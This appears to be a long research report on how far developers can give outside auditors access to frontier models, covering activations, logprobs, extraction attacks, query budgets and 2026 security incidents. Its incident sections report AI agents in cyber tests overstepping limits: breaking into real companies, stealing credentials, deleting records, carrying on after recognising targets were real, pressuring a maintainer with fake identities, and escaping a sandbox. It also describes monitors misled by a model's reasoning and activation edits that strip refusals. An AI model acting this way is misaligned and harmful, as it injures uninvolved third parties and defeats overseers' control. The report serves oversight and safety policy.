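Nearly all of these experiments on language models used models with public weights, many of them small. The exceptions are the attacks through commercial APIs, which gave the attackers neither activations nor gradients, and Anthropic's tests of its own models. No leading developer sells access to the activations of its strongest closed models, and Charnock and colleagues report that even invited evaluators often get only black-box access. Outsiders therefore have no direct measurement of what reading or changing a frontier model's activations would expose.

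The evidence on input recovery probably carries over best to frontier models. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not depend on a model's size, and they found no two prompts with matching activations in a 70-billion-parameter model either. Dong and colleagues recovered more of the prompt text from their 70-billion-parameter model than from smaller ones. But the proof assumes a standard design, and outsiders cannot check whether a closed model has one. The accuracy figures could also be different for a much larger model, so developers should assume that activations contain the prompt, but not that an auditor could recover 90% of it.

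In Anthropic's tests, changing the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, altered its behaviour. It is much less certain that editing one direction would remove such a model's refusals. The basic edit failed on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, which also builds closed frontier models. But another edit left Gemma 4 refusing fewer than 1% of harmful prompts, so the basic edit's failure is not evidence that a developer's safeguards would survive. Young's experiments did not include external filters, which these edits, like fine-tuning, cannot change.

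Research on small networks is not enough to establish whether a frontier model can be copied from its gradients, or to estimate how many gradients that would take. For now, the reason to restrict gradients is that auditors could use them to search for harmful prompts. That risk depends partly on what other access the auditor has. An auditor with a helpful-only model has no refusals to get past, but could still use gradients to find prompts that work on the public version.

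Developers could fill part of this gap without giving anyone new access. They already have the weights and activations, so they could run the published recovery attacks on their own models and report the accuracy, with an outside evaluator checking the method. A developer that refuses to share activations because they might reveal customers' text could then say how much text an auditor would recover.

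## What has gone wrong when outside testers were given access?

The attacks described so far were experiments by researchers who meant no harm. In 2026, outside testing of frontier models also led to real security incidents. Their causes included a guessable web address, a stolen API key, and test systems that could reach the internet. None of the incidents appears to have depended on access to logprobs, fine-tuning or activations.

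### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the plan.

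Anthropic confirmed very little of this. In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The rest of the account comes from an anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE, one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to work out where the model was. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group had reportedly avoided cyberattacks so that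 nobody would notice. Two days after the first report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

If the source is right, a dishonest tester used a genuine permission for something the developer had not approved. The group used a restricted model but did not get its weights. This was mostly a failure of ordinary security. A contractor's account should open only the models needed for the work, even if someone can guess where another model is.

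Refusing evaluators access would also have removed only a small part of the risk. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access to the model. He considered a leak almost inevitable.

### Tests that reached real companies

The company Irregular tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In its "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a simulated organisation's network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic supplied models without the filters and monitoring it uses for public versions, and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

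In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

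The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and found nothing else as serious. A later assessment by Anthropic adds details about the harm:

| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
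| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
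| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that its models had exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared the fictional target's name. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar admission from Meta.

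Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company's engineers normally check whether an invented name belongs to a real organisation, but missed a little-known domain. It reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's original figures, about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, are consistent with this. But Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually. Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic generally did, would probably miss it.

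The total number of incidents is still unclear. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The open internet connection caused all three, but only one began with a clash of names. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause should still be counted separately. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

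In these cases the models themselves caused the harm, taking credentials and records from outside companies that had no part in the testing. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued in most reruns.

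Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The models' behaviour made an ordinary security mistake much more harmful, but the mistake came first, and closing the connection would have been far easier than correcting the models.

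### An internet connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, but in this case it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are far higher than Irregular's, but the tests were too different for the comparison to show how much the deliberate internet access contributed.

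In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

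The access itself was partly at fault here. AISI had chosen to allow the connection, having judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The instructions were also at fault. The agents knew which simulated networks they could attack, but AISI had not told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

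AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, and could resume most of its work, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, and AISI also plans an outside review by METR. METR had not listed a report on either by 23 November.

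### The contrast with Hugging Face

The best-known incident of the summer occurred during OpenAI's internal evaluations, not through an outside tester's access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the models got around this by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI used to install packages. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the models' behaviour.

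The models in Irregular's tests had no barrier to break through. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that Anthropic's models had not "escaped" their test environment. The Hugging Face incident was therefore a harder security problem. It began in a developer's own tests, so keeping dangerous tests away from outsiders would not have prevented it.

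### Why testers get models without safeguards

All these tests involved models with some of their safeguards removed, because if a filter blocks a simulated attack, the tester can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. The developer needs to know this to decide how strong its filters must be and to estimate the damage if someone gets around them.

Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean turning off only its external safeguards, or also using a "helpful-only" version without safety training. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, it had turned off the external filters and monitoring, but the models were not helpful-only versions and still had their safety training. Safety training alone therefore did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic later tested the cyber filters of its model Claude Fable 5 on the incidents and found that the filters would have blocked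 all three.

A monitor can let a model attack the simulated targets in a hacking test and stop it when it tries to access anything else, whereas a filter that blocks all hacking would make the test pointless. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use such monitoring. It paused outside cyber tests of these models after the incidents and resumed them under the new conditions.

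By default, the test environment must now have no outside connection except to the model's API, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also let the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test. They should check that the challenge can be solved and tell the model what is off limits. Anthropic wants testers to instruct the model not to use the internet, because the models in Irregular's tests had been told only that they had no connection, which was false.

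Monitoring has to cover more than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts and found that those built to review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors also treated this as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Network traffic, which does not depend on what the model writes, triggered AISI's alarm.

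These rules limit what auditors can test. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the danger. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the most realistic tests would then depend on monitoring that neither company had in place before July.

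The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since issued broader advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitors, checking containment before restarting a test, and notifying the government and anyone affected.

### How evaluators protect what they are given

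Evaluators also hold things an intruder might want, such as API keys for unreleased models, test results and confidential information about the developer. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's precautions as of February.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For an unreleased model, only the researchers working on the evaluation can send it prompts or see its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming the developer even among themselves. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar event on a meeting-room screen, a bet on a prediction market, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a particular model.

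METR staff need a phishing-resistant login and can reach most services only from approved devices. It restricts which programs its computers can run and monitors its logs for signs of intrusion. It arranges security tests and audits at least once a year.

An attacker got around much of this a month later. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app largely written by AI. A bug in the app switched off the login without anyone noticing. The attacker stole an API key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR was used to heavy usage, received no bill, and had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

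The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. METR's internal barriers therefore limited the loss, but its rules about personal servers did not prevent the theft.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data. METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models in the viewer's database, which should have held nothing sensitive. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had exploited it or seen any private data.

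Both incidents involved honest evaluators and ordinary security mistakes, and asking developers for less access would not have made either one less likely. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, made its credentials expire sooner and added spending alerts where it can. Smaller evaluators may struggle to afford similar measures.

None of the organisations involved in these incidents has reported losing a model's weights. This is weak evidence that auditors could keep weights safe, because they may not have held any. METR's description of the sensitive material it handles includes API keys, model outputs and details of architectures and training, but not weights.

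## What do developers protect, and auditors lose, when outputs are withheld?

Fewer of the leading models return logprobs now than in 2024, although none of the 2026 incidents appears to have depended on them. OpenAI and Google introduced some of these restrictions after researchers had extracted part of a model. The companies described the later restrictions in a guide and a forum reply, but gave no reason for them there.

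### How access to scores has narrowed

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues worked best on APIs that offered both logprobs and logit bias. Logit bias raises or lowers the score of a chosen token, which can bring an unlikely token into the short list that the API returns. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, and Google added defences.

In 2023, OpenAI stopped giving customers logprobs for the text of their own prompts, so auditors lost a direct way to measure how likely a model was to produce a passage they had chosen.

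OpenAI still offers logprobs and logit bias on some models. In October 2026, its developer reference page *Create chat completion* listed up to 20 logprobs per token and a logit bias between −100 and 100 for models that support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request logprobs only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in the guide, don't have that setting, so customers get no logprobs from them.

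The restriction is older than GPT-6. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, traces it to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that GPT-5.1 and some later models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but at one point asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token produced a server error.

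Google at first promoted logprobs with a step-by-step guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. But access was unreliable. An error message in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* mentions a daily limit on logprobs requests, and one user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes access coming and going for almost a year.

A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs until the API suddenly began rejecting requests for them. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The one-line reply was that the API was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is thin evidence of a company's policy, but it matches the errors that users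 reported. Liu and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude among the models that return no probabilities.

Security is one possible motive for the later restrictions. Another is that a reasoning model may work out its answer before it writes the final text, so the probability of the last few words may indicate little about how sure it was. OpenAI also tells developers to remove temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. That could be a simplification for reasoning models, but it could also be a precaution, because Carlini and colleagues had warned that unrestricted temperature settings might leak scores.

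Ordinary customers lose useful information when a company withholds logprobs, whatever its motive. The developer who started the thread about GPT-5 had used them to estimate how much to trust answers drawn from a collection of documents, and had to stop when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

### The defences proposed in 2024

Carlini and colleagues suggested several ways to stop their attack or make it more expensive, each with a cost:

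| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks the attacks known in 2024 | They lose a way to steer word choice, for example to keep answers in a fixed format |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks the same attacks | They can ban a word but not make it slightly more or less likely |
| Refuse requests that combine logit bias and logprobs | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | They can use either feature, but not both at once |
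| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Keeps an attacker from collecting enough scores | The provider has to track everyone's queries together, which creates a privacy risk |
| Add noise to the scores | Blocks extraction if there is enough noise | The scores are less accurate |
| Build a different final layer | Removes the pattern that the attack relies on | The model is less efficient to run |
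| Add false dimensions to a finished model | Hides the true hidden dimension | Almost none |

Removing logprobs does not hide a model's scores if customers keep logit bias, because they can still work out the scores from which token the model chooses. The best attack needed 0.25 queries per score with the top five logprobs and 3.7 without any, about 15 times as many. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, knew of no way to recover full lists of scores without logit bias, but thought that removing it could make an API much less useful.

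Noise protects some secrets better than others. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the logits spoiled the recovered weights but did not hide the hidden dimension. The small inaccuracies from lower-precision weights protect even less. Carlini and colleagues' attack found LLaMA 7B's hidden dimension just as easily with 8-bit and 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

Making a model appear to have a different hidden dimension has little effect on customers but can mislead auditors. In a demonstration, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. An auditor who used the scores to check a model's size would get the wrong answer, just as an attacker would, so a developer that adopts this defence should tell its auditors.

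### What a short list of scores leaves out

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much uncertainty remains when an API shows only the K highest scores. Suppose an outsider in the kettle example sees only the raw scores of "stove" (4) and "table" (3). The two hidden tokens can score at most 3. Together they would have 35% of the probability if both scored 3, and almost none if both scored extremely low.

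The upper limit comes from this formula:

U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest visible score, and Z is the sum of e raised to each visible score. In the example, V is 4 and K is 2, so U is 40.2 / 114.9, or 35%. Nie and colleagues prove that U is also the greatest possible distance between two sets of probabilities that fit what the outsider has seen.

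Logprobs reveal more than raw scores do in this setting. If the API shows that "stove" has a probability of 66.2% and "table" 24.4%, the other two words must share the remaining 9.4%. The only thing the outsider doesn't know is how it is split between them.

On a small Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.91 when 20 raw scores were visible. With 20 logprobs visible, the hidden tokens held on average only 17.6% of the probability. Commercial APIs that return scores generally return logprobs, so the 17.6% figure is the relevant one for them, and a top-20 limit hides much less than the paper's more prominent figure of 0.91 suggests.

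### Copying a skill from scores and from text

Nie and colleagues also tested how well someone could copy a skill. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on primary-school maths problems, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. The copier started with the model as it was before this training and tried to gain the same 40.6 points. A copy that scored 24.3%, for example, would have recovered half of the added skill.

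| What the copier trained on | Copy's test score | Share of added skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with no access to the improved model | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores on general text (best of three methods) | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full scores on general text | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K scores on maths prompts | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full scores on maths prompts | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked answers from the improved model | 43.0% | 96% |

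A copier with no access recovered 8%, and the three runs behind the 12% figure ranged from 8% to 14%, so the copy gained almost nothing from top-K scores on maths prompts. But a copier can recover more than 12% from top-K scores, since one method recovered 28% using general text. That method also produced a copy whose probabilities were further from the improved model's than those of the copy made with no access.

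A copy can also closely resemble the improved model without gaining its skill. Training on full scores for general text removed 97% of the measured difference between the two models' probabilities on such text, but recovered only 15% of the skill. The copier in these tests saw how the improved model scored possible next tokens in a prompt, but not the solutions it would have written, whereas the 2,000 worked answers included the solution steps.

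Limiting the scores made no clear difference when Nie and colleagues repeated the test with short programming tasks. Top-K scores recovered 46% of the added skill, full scores 44% and generated text 100%.

All these copies started from the same base model as the target, an advantage that a real competitor would lack. When the target was almost three times as large as the copy, training on top-K scores brought the copy's probabilities no closer to the target's than training without access did, and full scores helped only slightly. Nie and colleagues did not measure how much skill such a copy would gain. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a frontier model, although the advantage of text over scores may well hold for one too.

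Withholding logprobs protects the model's output layer and makes one kind of copying harder. But a developer can't sell a language model without providing text, so any customer can still use the more effective method, which is to train another model on that text. The distillation campaign that OpenAI described in September 2026 targeted written reasoning, not logprobs.

### Detecting a silent change

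An audit applies to the model that the auditors tested, so its findings may no longer hold if the developer later changes the model without announcing it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the pattern that exposes a model's hidden dimension can also reveal such changes.

In the kettle example, the score for "table" was the average of the scores for "stove" and "counter", whatever the prompt. That relation came from the output table. If it stops holding, the developer has changed the output table. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the relation still holds, the change is somewhere else.

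| Scores for a fixed prompt | Relations between scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the output table alone |
| Different | Changed in a limited, low-rank way | Light fine-tuning by a common method called LoRA |
| Different | Changed more generally | Full fine-tuning |

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 70M, an open model whose developers saved many versions during training. A list of scores from one version fitted that version's relations, but not those of similar models or of the versions saved just before and after it. The method can therefore be very sensitive, but the researchers did not measure how often it would raise false alarms on a commercial API. They also left an efficient test for LoRA updates to future work.

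The same test could reveal that a company is selling access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. A dishonest company could avoid detection by training the model a little more, so a mismatch would not prove innocence.

Logprobs make the test much cheaper. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that learning the relations would cost $410 to $512 with five logprobs per response. The cost would rise to about $2,700 if the API returned slightly different scores for the same request, as OpenAI's did, and to more than $16,000 without logprobs. All of these methods need logit bias, and the cheaper ones need the bias to affect the reported logprobs, which OpenAI no longer allows.

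Auditors can look for changes more simply by sending the same prompts every week. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "stove" from 66% to 60%. On an API with stable scores, one logprob before the update and one after would show the difference. An auditor who sees only the chosen words would need about 1,000 answers before the update and 1,000 after for an 80% chance of noticing it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the scores vary between identical requests, the auditor first has to measure the normal variation, but still needs far fewer queries than with the chosen words alone.

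Newer methods also need probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to detect a switch to a less precise version of a model, and *Localize-and-Detect* uses them to search for poisoned training data.

Without logits, auditors are also less likely to catch a developer that passes on false answers. In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, probes based only on the answers did no better than chance at detecting this deception.

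Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the leak as a useful feature, because it helps customers hold providers accountable and competitors gain little from knowing the hidden dimension. This argument is sound for the hidden dimension but weaker for hidden prompts, which they called an already known threat. A year later, Finlayson and other researchers recovered far more of a chat model's hidden prompts from logprobs than an earlier method had from text alone, so businesses with confidential prompts have reason to want public logprobs restricted.

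### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of these steps, or nothing. A code sample in OpenAI's forum shows that its API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can't read.

An obvious reason to hide a model's reasoning steps is to make the model harder to copy. Nie and colleagues recovered 96% of the added maths skill from step-by-step solutions, and they cite DeepSeek's earlier finding that training on a model's written reasoning can pass on its reasoning ability. Hiding the steps might therefore slow copying more than removing logprobs does, but the maths experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a copy trained only on final answers. Another reason to hide the raw reasoning is that it may include harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

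Replacing a model's outputs with a summary hurts an evaluator more than someone trying to copy the model. In Anthropic's examination, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, and a summary could easily omit such a rare remark. Apollo Research and OpenAI also could not have used a summary for their joint experiment, because researchers had to delete o3's remarks about being tested.

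Even raw reasoning is an incomplete record. Signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested appeared far more often in its activations than in its written reasoning, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors. Auditors should therefore also ask for records of what the model did.

Developers have been more willing to share raw reasoning with vetted evaluators than with customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and about how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not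 have made them very hard to shut down.

The companies could not veto METR's public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly noted a removal only when it thought the removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its assessment, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

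## Can a query budget stop extraction and still allow a thorough audit?

Even if a developer withholds scores and reasoning, a competitor can train a model on the text of the answers. The developer can limit how much text each user collects by setting a query budget, which caps the number of requests a user may send or the amount of output they may receive. But auditors also need a lot of output, especially when looking for rare failures.

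### Choosing a unit

A budget can count requests, tokens, lists of scores, money or time. Requests are the easiest to count, but they vary widely in size, and some tests need far more of them than others. A cap of 10,000 requests would allow 10,000 short questions, but only 50 hacking exercises if an agent sends 200 requests in each.

The strength of an audit's evidence depends on the number of independent trials. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test to detect resellers that secretly substitute a different model. The test counts each call, rather than each token, as a trial because the tokens within one answer depend on each other. Detecting a reseller that substitutes the model in 1% of answers takes 10 to 100 times as many calls as detecting one that does so in 10%, depending on how clearly the two models differ.

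Tokens are a better measure than requests of how much training material someone could collect, but a token cap restricts auditors who need long agent transcripts. If the API returns scores, the developer should count those too. A 500-token answer comes with 500 lists of scores, and a list covering a 100,000-token vocabulary contains 5,000 times as many numbers as a top-20 list. A request cap designed for text could therefore be far too loose for an auditor who receives full logits.

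A spending cap limits the damage from a stolen key, such as the one METR lost. A rate limit restricts requests per hour or day but not the total. An attacker can continue for months, so a rate limit can hinder them less than it hinders an auditor who has only a week.

Liu and colleagues propose using query counts to measure how well a model protects passages memorised from its training data. Their standard requires that an outsider with black-box access need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make the model output a protected passage, or about a million when b = 20. A developer could base a query budget on this figure, but it doesn't measure how many queries someone needs to copy the model's abilities.

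### Query counts from attacks and audits

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that early extraction methods needed millions of queries and that newer ones choose their prompts more efficiently. A query cap based on past attacks may therefore soon be too high to stop extraction.

Copying a narrow skill takes few queries. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, reports that training on 3,000 questions and answers raised a small model's score on a school maths test by 10.4 points. By contrast, the smallest of the three campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) involved over 150,000 exchanges.

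Safety tests vary just as widely in the number of answers they use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, needed a few hundred thousand answers to measure a rare security flaw by direct sampling. The table compares these published counts only roughly, because their units differ.

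| Purpose | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: find the hidden dimension or output layer of OpenAI models (Carlini and colleagues) | API queries | Under 2 million to under 40 million |
| Attack: copy a maths skill (Nie and colleagues) | Worked answers | 2,000 |
| Attack: improve a small model's maths (Khilar) | Questions and answers | 3,000 |
| Attack: DeepSeek's campaign, reported in February 2026 (Anthropic) | Exchanges | Over 150,000 |
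| Audit: detect lies (Goyal and colleagues) | Transcripts per model | 100 to 3,000 |
| Test: repeat the same prompts (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*) | Answers per model | 9,000 |
| Test: OpenAI's own check of o1 for deception (cited by Reichherzer and colleagues) | Prompts | 100,000 |
| Test: measure a rare security flaw directly (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Answers | A few hundred thousand |

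No single query cap would stop every extraction attack and still allow every audit. A limit of 3,000 answers would allow a lie-detection audit, but it would also give an attacker enough worked solutions to copy a narrow maths skill. A limit of 100,000 would have constrained even DeepSeek's campaign, but it would also prevent auditors from directly measuring the rarest failures.

### How much a clean result proves

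If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the highest rate the auditor can't rule out is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in 1983, and Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The third column below shows how many failures there could be in a billion uses of the model at the remaining rate.

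| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be zero. A limit of 0.03% may be good enough for rude answers, but not for usable instructions for a weapon. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, which is unlikely if some users are trying to make the model fail.

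Related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones. If an auditor writes 10,000 prompts in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 10,000 prompts then provide as much evidence as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 0.1%, or up to a million failures in a billion uses. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

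Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is based on the previous reply. That trial can still be very informative. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack does not succeed, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers in a test for a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. A request cap that stops the expert halfway could therefore deprive the audit of far more evidence than a hundred random prompts would provide.

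### Searching where failures are likely

Auditors can use fewer queries by concentrating on places where they expect to find something. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) examines how to detect whether a model has trained on a particular dataset when only some positions in a text show signs of this. If 2% of positions are informative, random sampling needs about 50 times as many queries as testing only those positions. A real auditor also has to use some queries to find them.

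*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a test set of 1,000 queries to predict the worst failures among 100,000. An auditor using this method has to estimate the probability of failure for each test query from repeated answers or word probabilities. The forecasts can also change with the choice of test queries.

The ALE method by Reichherzer and colleagues reduces the number of answers needed much further. It compares word probabilities before and after safety training, uses the difference to simulate a version that fails often, and infers the real model's failure rate from that version. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers and a less demanding unlabelled scan, it estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

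ALE requires the complete word probabilities of both versions, which the leading commercial APIs don't provide. If a developer withholds them to prevent extraction, the auditor may need hundreds of times as many answers. ALE also measures only failures that the auditor has already defined, so an auditor still has to try many different prompts to discover unknown ones.

Other research is on efficient audits that need only text. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for choosing informative queries in fairness audits of language models. Its results apply only to the chosen measure and the model as tested, so the auditor has to run more queries after an update.

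### Distillation campaigns and account limits

In 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on distillation. The table combines figures from its February report, its June letter to US lawmakers (described in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026), and its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

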